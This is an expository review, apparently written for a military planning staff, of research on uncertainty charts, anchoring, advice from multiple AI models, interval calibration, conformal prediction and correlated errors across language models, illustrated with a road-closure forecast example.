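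For each forecast, participants chose a ship to carry goods across an icy strait. The small ship cost £1,000 but could break only ice up to 1 metre thick, and thicker ice would spoil the cargo at a further cost of £8,000. The large ship cost £5,000 and could handle thicker ice. If p is the chance of thick ice, the expected cost of the small ship is

£1,000 + p × £8,000

which equals £5,000 when p is 50 percent. At 30 percent the small ship costs £3,400 on average and is the better choice. At 70 percent it costs £6,600 and the large ship is better. At 50 percent it makes no difference to someone who cares only about average cost.

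Participants also gave their best guess of the thickness and the maximum they thought possible. The researchers recorded where participants looked. When the chart had a median line, their gaze stayed significantly closer to the median during the ship decision, and their best guesses were also closer to it. They kept looking at the line even when asked about the maximum, for which the median is of little use, but the maximums they gave did not differ significantly with and without the line.

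Participants also chose a ship and gave a best guess faster when they had the line, but they took longer to state a maximum. The text reports significance tests for these differences but not the number of seconds, so it is hard to say how much time a staff would gain or lose.

Not all of this should count as anchoring bias. Participants had no other source of information about the ice, and the median is a good best guess. If errors in either direction are equally bad, it keeps the average error smallest. Someone who moves her best guess toward the median line may have read the chart more accurately. The eye movements are more worrying, because people who concentrate on the middle when asked about the extremes may overlook information they need.

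Box plots caused a different problem. Participants consistently gave a maximum between the top of the box and the top of the whisker. This was too low, because the key stated that the top of the whisker was the 90th percentile, so one outcome in ten would be higher. When participants first saw a box plot, they took twice as long to look at the key as they did with the fan chart, and spent 7.8 percent of their time on it, compared with 17.4 percent. Perhaps they thought they already knew what a box plot meant, which is a risky assumption because conventions vary. In the inflation experiment, for example, the whiskers covered 99 percent of outcomes.

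Mulder and colleagues recommend fan charts and spaghetti plots instead, because participants largely read their extremes correctly. This may overrate the spaghetti plot. Participants usually gave the highest of the ten lines as the maximum, but if the model is sound and the real outcome behaves like one more run, the outcome has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten. The top line is therefore about as poor a maximum as the end of the whisker.

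An earlier survey, published by Mulder and colleagues in 2020, put the same questions to 12 experts (academics and professional forecasters) and 99 non-experts from industry and the public. According to their summary, both groups gave best guesses significantly closer to the median when an unfamiliar type of chart had a median line. The line also led non-experts, unlike the students, to underestimate the extremes. Twelve experts are too few to show how much expertise helps, but the result gives no reason to think that expertise protects people from the effect. Because the two studies had different results for the maximum, it is uncertain whether a median line makes people less prepared for a bad outcome.

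Kale and colleagues found even smaller effects in a larger experiment, in which 622 American participants played a game similar to fantasy sports. Each chart compared the points a team might score with and without a new player, using intervals, animated outcomes, density plots or quantile dot plots. Each participant used one type of chart, with a line marking each mean for half the session. They estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for him to improve the team's chance of winning a $3.17 million prize. That chance was 50 percent without him, so he was worth the price only if he raised it above about 82 percent.

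Without mean lines, estimates were wrong by an average of 8.6 percentage points with quantile dot plots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animated outcomes and 14.8 with intervals. Adding the lines changed these errors very little. When the distributions were narrow compared with the width of the chart, the lines increased the average error by 0.8 points. When the distributions were wide, the lines slightly improved estimates with intervals and density plots. The lines generally made decisions a little worse, increasing the average bias by about 2 percentage points in the chance of winning, except with quantile dot plots of narrow distributions, where they removed the bias. Kale and colleagues concluded that density plots without mean lines seemed to support the best decisions overall, although dot plots produced the best estimates.

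Participants' descriptions of their methods help explain why the lines made so little difference. Of the 442 people who gave usable answers, 62 percent said they judged the distance between the two distributions and didn't mention their spread. Only 8 percent mentioned taking the spread into account. People who look only at the distance are already comparing centres, and a line just makes that easier. Ignoring the spread can lead to large errors. Suppose the staff compares two routes with expected closures of 36 and 44 hours. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 hours and the errors are independent, the first route has a 71 percent chance of reopening before the second. If each has a standard deviation of 3 hours, the chance is 97 percent, even though the distance on the chart is still 8 hours.

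Density plots and quantile dot plots have a visible peak, so removing the mean line does not hide the centre of a symmetrical distribution. Of the 67 people who began with mean lines and relied on them, 44 still tried to estimate the means by eye after the lines disappeared. This suggests that a staff should let people study the distribution before marking its centre, though Kale and colleagues studied comparisons between two distributions, not estimates of a single quantity.

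Words next to a chart can also influence people. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit after seeing a forecast with numerical uncertainty and a statement of the forecaster's confidence. When 25 percent of the forecast crossed the danger limit, people were generally more likely to switch off the circuit if the forecaster had low confidence. At 50 and 75 percent, they were less likely to. They seem to have treated a low-confidence forecast as weaker evidence, whether it suggested danger or safety. An engineer who adds "low confidence" to the closure forecast should therefore make clear whether the displayed range already allows for her doubts, because planners may otherwise discount the forecast twice.

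### When the forecast turns out wrong

The second part of *Anchors aweigh?* tracked people's estimates through a forecast error. Central bankers consider it good for expectations to be "anchored". If firms and workers expect inflation to stay near the target, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps keep it there. A central bank therefore wants people's expectations to stay close to its forecast. But planners' expectations don't affect how long the closure lasts, so a staff wants its planners to move toward a forecast only as far as is justified.

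Participants saw 12 years of invented inflation figures and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as single figures or with a fan chart covering 70 or 90 percent of outcomes, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast, and revised again. Finally they saw an updated forecast. The abstract lists 1,600 participants, but everyone completed two runs and the analysis covers 1,598 observations, so there were probably about 800 people.

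Before people saw any forecast for the final year, 65 percent of their estimates for that year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. The share rose to 90 percent after the bank's forecast, fell back to 65 percent after the error and recovered to 84 percent after the update. The next table compares how far people's estimates were from the bank's forecast when they had seen a fan chart and when they had seen only single figures. Errors were "unlucky" if they took inflation away from the bank's final-year forecast.

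| Stage | Extra distance with a fan chart, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 0.03 |
| After an error of any kind | −0.01 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky error | −0.05 |
| After a large unlucky error | −0.12 |
| After a large unlucky error that raised inflation | −0.25 |
| After the updated forecast | 0.01 (not significant) |

Single figures therefore drew estimates slightly closer at first, and fan charts softened the reaction to the worst errors. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy and put its benefit at about five times its drawback. That ratio depends on the last kind of error, a large miss that raised inflation. Across all errors in the experiment, the average benefit was close to zero. The initial difference of 0.03 points is also small compared with an average distance of roughly 0.3, so replacing single figures with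 fan charts would hardly reduce anchoring.

It is harder to judge whether the softer reaction to errors is good for a staff. In the experiment, the bank's forecasts were the best possible by design, so people were right to stay close to them even after a miss. A real model that misses badly may have a fault, and then planners should move away from it. A fan chart can help them tell whether a miss is ordinary or a sign of a fault. If the closure forecast was 36 hours and the route reopened after 50, the outcome was within the 90 percent band and gives little reason to distrust the model. A closure of 60 hours or more should happen only about once in 120 forecasts, so it is worth investigating.

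Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident. McMahon and colleagues asked for a range that would "almost certainly" contain the true value. Most participants gave one narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which contains only the middle half of the values. For a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval would be nearly three times that wide. Seeing a fan chart widened people's ranges by an average of 5.5 percent of the interquartile range. The 90 percent fan widened them by about 10 percent, while the 70 percent fan had no significant effect immediately after the first forecast. The wider band is therefore the better choice for a staff that wants planners to take long closures seriously, but a picture alone is unlikely to correct such large errors.

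### Should the central value be shown?

People often need a single number. Kay and colleagues kept a point estimate in their bus display because riders wanted one and had to decide quickly. A planner who must enter a reopening time in a convoy timetable also needs one. If the display doesn't give her the median, she has to estimate it by eye, which takes longer and adds error.

For decisions that depend on a threshold, the median is enough only when the break-even chance is 50 percent, as it was for the ships. A participant could make the right choice just by checking whether the median line was above or below 1 metre. If spoiled cargo cost £16,000 instead, the break-even chance would fall to 25 percent. At a 30 percent chance of thick ice, the small ship would cost £5,800 on average and the large one would be the better choice. The median line would still be below 1 metre, so anyone who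 relied on it would choose the wrong ship. Military and emergency decisions often have a low break-even chance too, because running out of fuel or medicine is usually much worse than carrying a reserve.

A central line is even less useful when the worst case matters most. Mulder and colleagues advise against one for maximum flood levels. They cite research which found that the central line on the American hurricane map known as the "cone of uncertainty" distracted people from other possible tracks.

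The case against drawing a central line depends more on what people need to read from the chart than on proof that the line causes anchoring. None of these experiments measured the weight of advice with and without the line. Mulder's students had no estimates of their own, unlike an officer who has seen the damage and thinks the closure will last 60 hours. Leaving out the line might make her rely less on the model, or she might just spend a few seconds finding the middle of the chart.

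A line at the decision threshold is probably more useful. Kale and colleagues drew one on their charts, and 36 percent of the participants who described their methods said they judged how much of the distribution lay beyond it. The researchers suspect the line encouraged this. For the convoy, the staff could use a quantile dot plot with a line at 45 hours and give the median of 36 hours in a note below for whoever fills in the timetable.

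## Do estimates from several models weaken the pull of any one?

The forecasting screen could show estimates of 36, 50 and 90 hours from three models instead of a single estimate. A planner who wanted to stay close to one of them would first have to decide what to do with the other two. Experiments suggest that a competing number weakens an anchor only under some conditions, and that people follow advice more readily when its sources agree, whether or not the agreement makes the advice more likely to be right. Most of the studies with AI advice used yes-or-no questions, so applying their findings to estimates in hours is an inference.

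### Averaging, choosing and following the majority

The average of the three forecasts is about 59 hours. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If three unbiased models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 hours. The gain is smaller if the models share errors. The average also depends on which models the staff has. A fourth forecast of 38 hours would lower it to 53.5.

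The planner could instead choose one forecast. An officer who already thinks the closure will last 60 hours might pick 50 because it is closest to her own figure, while a supply officer who fears running out of fuel might pick 90. Choosing works well only if people can tell which model is best for this closure. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people like to choose among opinions but rarely do better than a simple average.

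Following the majority is harder with numbers than with yes-or-no answers, because forecasts in hours rarely match. The planner could trust the two closest forecasts, 36 and 50, and use their midpoint, 43. Or she could count how many forecasts exceed 45 hours, the threshold for taking the detour. Two of the three do, so the convoy should take the detour by this count, but not by the midpoint, which is below the threshold. Counting votes this way gives the same answer as checking whether the middle forecast, here 50, exceeds the threshold.

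Before combining the forecasts, the staff should ask why they differ so much. If each model's errors had a standard deviation of 10 hours, the gap between the highest and lowest of three independent, unbiased forecasts would reach 54 hours in fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures. Either at least one model is much less accurate than that, or the models are forecasting different things, such as reopening to light vehicles and reopening to heavy ones.

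People use all three strategies. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked participants to manage a Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so sending them paid off when the chance of a freezing night was at least 20 percent. Participants made 18 decisions with a single forecast and then 12 with several. In the first experiment, 80 people saw seven evenly spread forecasts as separate curves. When asked how they had decided, 23 described using the average or median, 20 the worst case and 10 the majority. Another 76 people saw only the outer bounds of the same forecasts, and 32 of them described using the worst case.

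When the forecasts were evenly spread, participants gave the worst case a weight of about 0.75 in their decisions and the best case about 0.25, whichever chart they saw. If planners weighted hours in the same way, a best case of 36 and a worst case of 90 would produce an estimate of 76.5, well above the average of 59.

In the second experiment, 19 forecasts lay close together and one stood apart. When the outlier was the best case, participants gave the best-case end of the range a weight of 0.14, about what they would have given it by ignoring the outlier and averaging the rest. When the outlier was the worst case, they gave the best-case end 0.64, compared with 0.85 if they had ignored the outlier. A lone pessimistic forecast therefore had more influence than a lone optimistic one, which had almost none. On the route, the 90 would probably still raise estimates, even from planners who consider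 it an outlier.

The same participants were reluctant to spend, typically sending blankets only when the chance of frost reached about 31 percent rather than 20. Their pessimism about the forecasts partly made up for this reluctance. The experiments can't show which strategy was best, because Sarma and colleagues deliberately left open which forecast was right.

### Does a second number weaken the first?

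A relevant number does not reliably cancel a misleading one. In *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, Whyte and Sebenius (1997) gave 105 MBA students and 135 experienced managers an unreliable figure just before a negotiation. The figure shifted their opening offers, targets and the worst terms they would accept, even though they also had relevant figures, such as the financial consequences of failing to agree.

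Anchoring affected groups as much as individuals. Groups usually adopted the view that most members held before the discussion or, if there was no majority, averaged the members' estimates. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so a staff meeting is a poor substitute for a second forecast. If six officers have all seen the 36 and each estimates 9 hours too low because of it, their average is also 9 hours too low.

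Extreme anchors may be easier to dismiss when people also see a second, moderate one. In three experiments, *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* compared people who saw one anchor with people who saw two. With a single anchor, estimates moved toward it as usual. With a second, moderate anchor, an extremely high first anchor led to lower estimates than a moderately high one, and an extremely low first anchor led to higher estimates than a moderately low one. Data from eBay auctions in the United States and China showed a similar pattern. If this holds for forecasts, planners who see 50 and 300 hours would give lower estimates than those who see 50 and 90. Adding a second model would then protect planners more against absurd forecasts, which they might have questioned anyway, than against forecasts that are wrong but believable.

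*Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* reports a more encouraging result. Participants decided how much stock to order before they knew the demand. They had several possible anchors and did not always use the same one, but tended to choose one closer to the best order. Groups of three were as inclined to anchor as individuals but made fewer errors. Perhaps people can choose well among anchors when they understand how each relates to the decision, which is difficult with three unexplained forecasts.

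*Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023) tested an irrelevant anchor, an advertisement for garages at €60,000, and a relevant one, the car's asking price. Its 390 participants estimated the fair market price of six used cars from a German website. When the asking price was hidden, the advertisement raised the average estimate from about €9,400 to €10,400. When the asking price was visible, the advertisement had no detectable effect. The asking price seems to have blocked the advertisement's influence, but it had an influence of its own. In comparable groups that did not see the advertisement, estimates averaged about €10,900 with the asking price and €9,400 without it. The researchers recruited these groups through different websites, so the difference may not be due to the asking price alone.

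Haag and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could reduce the asking price's influence on people's estimates of a car's value. Some participants saw a traffic light based on the model's prediction of that value. It was green if the asking price was within 10 percent of the prediction, yellow if it was within 20 percent and red otherwise. A green light brought estimates about €1,900 closer to the asking price than those of the group with no support. With a red light, estimates were no closer than that group's, and the researchers concluded that the AI had reduced anchoring on unfair prices.

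That conclusion depends on comparing red lights with green ones, but a buyer facing an inflated price would want to know whether a red light is better than no light. The published coefficients imply that estimates for cars with a red light were only about €460 further from the asking price than those of the group without support. The standard error of this difference, calculated from the reported ones, is about €830, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding an explanation of the model's prediction reduced the difference to about €110. No form of support significantly reduced the estimates' error when the asking price was visible, and the researchers measured that error against the model's predictions, not actual sale prices.

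The light also gave no competing number. For an Opel Corsa listed at €7,500, the model predicted €5,193, but the light only showed that the price was unfair. Someone who wants to move away from an anchor still has to decide how far. If a contractor has told the staff that the route will be closed for 90 hours, a warning that this looks unlikely doesn't tell the officer how far to adjust her own estimate. A forecast of 50 hours would at least give her a number to adjust toward, though this study can't show whether it would make her more accurate.

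### Do several AIs make people more accurate?

Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant did one of three tasks, using short profiles of 50 cases to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Participants answered, read the advice and could then change their answer. Their first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

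The advice came from simulated AIs. Each was a decision tree (a chain of simple questions about the profile) that was right on 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned the main reasons for each prediction into a short explanation. The main comparison was between panels of one, three and five AIs and included 260 of the participants.

On the income task, average accuracy rose from about 70.6 percent with one AI to 73.7 percent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 percent. Panel size had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result was close to significance. Each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit and does not establish three as the ideal number.

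Simple arithmetic shows how much help a panel could have given. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78.4 percent of cases, and with five the figure is 83.7 percent. These trees learned from the same cases, so their errors were probably not independent and the real ceiling was lower. Even so, the people who saw three AIs on the dating task had a median accuracy of 68 percent, and would have been right 70 percent of the time had they simply copied one of them.

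The other 88 participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice, compared with three plain AIs, so there is little reason to give forecasting models personalities.

A second opinion can also stop people from following good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Three groups also saw another person's judgment, drawn from people who had agreed with the AI on about 77, 50 or 30 percent of the reviews, depending on the group. All three groups followed the AI less often than people who saw only its answers, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and they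 took longer to decide.

These changes can cancel out because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. For every percentage point by which the share of right answers that people reject rises, the share of wrong answers they follow has to fall by three points to keep accuracy constant. The required fall grows with the AI's accuracy, reaching nine points when the AI is right 90 percent of the time.

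Participants were not very selective about which second opinions swayed them. Their overreliance on the AI fell most when the second opinion came from the people who agreed with it least. Someone who agrees on only 6 of 20 reviews with an AI that is right on 15 can be right on 11 at most, which is slightly better than guessing, and only by being right every time the AI is wrong. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. A weak second forecast could therefore make planners doubt a good one, whether the weak forecast comes from a person or an AI.

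Letting people request a second opinion may work better. In a third experiment with 336 people, Lu and colleagues found that those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so although the researchers compared them with similar participants, this evidence is weaker than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Having the option did not increase decision time.

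### What agreement and disagreement do

Tsuchiya and Baba found much larger differences between unanimous and divided panels than between panels of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of initial disagreements in which people switched to the majority's answer.

| Task | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, 2–1 | Five AIs, unanimous | Five AIs, 4–1 | Five AIs, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
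| Income | 84 | 44 | 88 | 74 | 30 |
| Reoffending | 56 | 28 | 67 | 38 | 21 |
| Dating | 63 | 35 | 65 | 42 | 28 |

People usually followed a unanimous panel, whether the panel was right or wrong. On the income task with three AIs, participants who were wrong at first switched to the correct answer 90 percent of the time when all three AIs gave it. Those who were right at first kept their answer only 21 percent of the time when all three AIs were wrong. When one AI dissented, participants kept their correct answers more often (60 percent) but corrected their mistakes less often (46 percent).

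With three AIs, the advice generally improved accuracy even when the panel was split. With five, it improved accuracy after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split, and participants' confidence also tended to fall after a 3–2 split. Some participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be right, while others said they felt pressure to go along with it.

Part of this difference was reasonable, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. Another part may not have come from the panels. Whether the AIs agreed depended on the case rather than on random assignment, and a profile on which all five agree is probably easier for people too. The table therefore can't show how much behaviour would change if the same advice appeared with and without a dissenting opinion.

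Mishra, Holstein and colleagues came closer to testing that in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave its overall verdict on each car, and half the participants also saw two assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy.

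Participants still treated agreement among the assessments as a sign of accuracy. Seeing that the assessments agreed raised the share who followed a correct verdict from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but lowered the share who rejected a wrong one from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Seeing that the assessments disagreed changed almost nothing. The share who followed a correct verdict went from 68.8 to 69.4 percent, and the share who rejected a wrong one went from 46.2 to 46.7 percent. The researchers had predicted that seeing the separate assessments would help most when the assessments conflicted.

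Visible agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right more often than not. The same reaction to an AI that was right less than about 58 percent of the time would have made people less accurate. Participants also had little reason to treat the two assessments as independent, since the same language model had produced both in separate requests.

These results seem to conflict with Tsuchiya and Baba's, in which divided panels persuaded people much less than unanimous ones. One possible reason is that Mishra and colleagues kept an overall verdict on the screen, so participants could follow it without resolving the conflict. Another is that the assessments disagree in cases where people already trust the advice less. Even when the separate assessments were hidden, participants tended to reject wrong verdicts more often for cars on which the assessments disagreed,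 although the evidence for this was weak.

If a staff displays forecasts of 36, 50 and 90 hours under a large "combined forecast: 59", planners might simply use the 59. Leaving out the combined figure would make the disagreement harder to ignore, but planners would then have to combine the forecasts themselves, which takes time, and they might just pick a favourite. A staff that does show a combined figure should put the likely reason for the disagreement next to it, for example that the 90-hour forecast assumes the bridge needs replacing.

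Whether forecasts agree also depends on the question. All three predict a closure of more than 24 hours, two predict more than 45 and only one predicts more than 60. An officer told that "all the models agree" the route will be closed for over a day might be too confident about a timetable that depends on whether it opens after 40 hours or 80. The spread between forecasts also isn't a probability, as the misread dot plots showed. Before relying on agreement, the staff should check whether past forecasts that were close together had smaller errors than those that were far apart.

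## Can the displayed ranges and the models' independence be trusted?

A range of 20 to 52 hours helps planners only if closures end inside it about as often as the display indicates. Three forecasts are much better than one only if the models make different mistakes. Most of the recent tests of these conditions concern language models, which a staff might use because they can read damage reports and engineers' messages. In these tests, the models' ranges were usually too narrow, and models from different companies often made the same errors. Planners can use a record of past forecasts to correct much of the error in the ranges, provided that new closures resemble old ones.

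### How often do the intervals contain the true value?

A model's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value 90% of the time. To check this, the staff calculates the percentage of past closures that ended inside the interval the model gave beforehand. For a calibrated model, the standard error of this percentage is 3 points with 100 closures and about 7 with 20, so 16 hits out of 20 are only weak evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

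A model could pass this check by giving very wide intervals, so researchers also use a score that penalises width. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the outcome's distance outside the interval, and lower is better. If the closure lasts 40 hours, the range of 20 to 52 scores 32 and a range of 10 to 62 scores 52. If it lasts 55 hours, the narrower range scores 32 + 20 × 3 = 92 and the wider one still scores 52.

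Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search older articles first. No model's intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1 percent, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, reached 61.5 percent. All the models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Most covered over 80 percent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of answers above 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so the latest models may have narrowed the gap.

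Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its ranges more likely to contain the answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly small models on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% intervals and 64% when it was asked for 99% intervals.

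Suppose the closure model's range of 20 to 52 hours, labelled 90 percent, contains only 75 percent of outcomes. If closure times are still normally distributed around 36 hours, their standard deviation is 14 hours instead of 10. A true 90 percent range would run from 13 to 59 hours, and the chance of a closure longer than 45 hours would be 26 percent instead of 18. Staff who take the detour whenever this chance exceeds 20 percent would wrongly decide against it.

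Ranges with good average coverage can also have poor coverage for some groups. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) describes a model whose 95% intervals had about the right coverage across all populations. The intervals contained every observation in 57 percent of the populations, but fewer than 80 percent of observations in 6 percent of them. A closure model might give ranges that are too wide for fallen trees and too narrow for damaged bridges, so the staff should check coverage separately for each kind of damage.

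### Correcting a range with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to correct its ranges, and doesn't require knowing how the model produces those ranges. Suppose the staff has a record of 39 closures, with the 90% interval the model gave for each. The version that Epstein and colleagues used corrects the model's intervals in three steps.

1. Score each past forecast by how far the outcome fell outside the interval. A closure of 60 hours with a range of 20 to 52 scores 8. An outcome inside the range gets a negative score, equal to its distance from the nearer bound, so a closure of 50 hours scores −2.
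2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (39 + 1) = 36, rounding up if the position is not a whole number.
3. Move both ends of the new interval outward by that score. If it is 7 hours, 20 to 52 becomes 13 to 59. A negative score would narrow the interval.

The method works because, if the new closure is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in a ranking of old and new scores together. The chance that it is among the lowest 36 is therefore 36/40, or 90 percent. With fewer than nine past closures, the method can't give a finite 90 percent interval, because the chance that the new score falls below even the largest past score is less than 90 percent.

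Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this guarantee holds on average over many forecasts. It does not mean that this particular closure has a 90 percent chance of ending between 13 and 59 hours. The coverage also depends on which closures happen to be in the record, and with 39 of them it will typically be about 5 percentage points above or below 90. The staff could correct separately for bridges, but would need at least nine past bridge closures.

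In tests by Epstein and colleagues, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level. It also improved the score for 90% intervals by about 25 percent, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width. However, they took the questions for the correction from the same collection as the test questions, and the method should work under that condition.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. War can easily break this condition. The staff's record may cover only floods and landslides, while the new closure involves an enemy who shells repair crews. If the attacks add 20 hours to every closure, the corrected range of 13 to 59 will contain only about 58 percent of outcomes, and the screen will not show that coverage has fallen. The enemy may also target the routes that the staff most needs to reopen.

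Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to adapt the method. One gives more weight to past cases that resemble present conditions, which requires knowing how conditions have changed. The other adjusts the range after each new hit or miss, so it can adapt only as fast as outcomes arrive. If the staff sees one closure every few weeks, conditions may have changed again before the range has adjusted. Until then, the staff should treat the stated 90 percent as applying only to peacetime.

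### How much is another model worth?

The gain from averaging the three forecasts depends on how far the models share their errors. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If n models are equally accurate, each with error variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

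Adding models shrinks the second term but doesn't change r. With r = 0.6 and three models, the variance of the average is 0.73 times that of a single model. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, the average's errors have a standard deviation of 8.6 hours, compared with 5.8 if the models' errors were independent. The panel therefore reduces variance about as much as 1.4 independent models would (1 divided by 0.73). The next table gives this figure for other cases.

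| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Wrongly assuming that the models are independent also makes their combined range too narrow. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a 90% interval calculated as if three models were independent would contain only 73% of outcomes. The staff can avoid this by applying conformal prediction to the past errors of the models' average, which already include any errors the models share.

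The formula covers only the scatter of the errors, not a bias that all the models share.

### How often do language models make the same error?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices. In a second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of the best models may be the least diverse.

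Later studies found much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent models, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that they would have been right 99.99 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative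 LLMs* (2026), five models that searched for cryptographic software were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

Errors in choosing an answer differ from errors in estimating hours, and there is less evidence on numerical estimates. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When two models of average accuracy came from different companies, their differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, close to the 0.6 in the example. But the human ratings were also judgments.

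*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These are older models, and the questions' yes-or-no outcomes inflate the figure, because two models that answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without either making a specific mistake.

The clearest example of correlated errors in numerical forecasts comes from epidemiology, where most models are not language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines a combined forecast of COVID-19 in the United States that had 34 percent less error than a simple baseline. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, the reduction could in theory have been 97 percent. Bias probably explains some of the shortfall, but groups of the models also had error correlations above 0.95.

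A staff that can run only a few models should therefore look for ones whose forecasts differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) scored every allowed way of drawing five forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions. On a scale where perfect forecasts earn 100 points, the best panel lost about 1.7 points without Grok 4 and less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts were less like the others'. The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

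A difference in company is a poor guide to whether two models make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead compared texts from 38 models by how much space a compression program could save by storing them together. Even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Byun and Wilder (2026) found in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people's errors aren't fully independent of the models' either, so a human estimate may add less than a staff hopes.

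### Do several answers from one model help?

A staff with only one model could ask it for several estimates. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether this reduces the model's anchoring. The models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a supposedly random number 1.5 times too high or too low. They gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged.

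The anchoring index for Qwen3, a small model, fell from 0.946 with one estimate to 0.338 with five, but for gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so it describes ratios. If the true closure were 36 hours, the anchors would be 24 and 54 hours. With one estimate, Qwen3's answers would be about 115 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one, compared with 32 percent higher with five. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap would grow from 3 to 17 percent.

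These are descriptive averages, and Jhang did not confirm either change with a statistical test. In another simulation, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tried 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, anchors and analysis choices, and found anchoring indices from strongly negative to strongly positive. Because results can vary this much, the staff would have to test its own model with its own prompt, for example by running the same damage report with and without a contractor's guess of 90 hours.

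Jhang's models also produced all five estimates in one response, so each could influence the next. A display should label them as one model's answers, or planners may mistake them for agreement among independent estimators.

### When everything agrees on the wrong number

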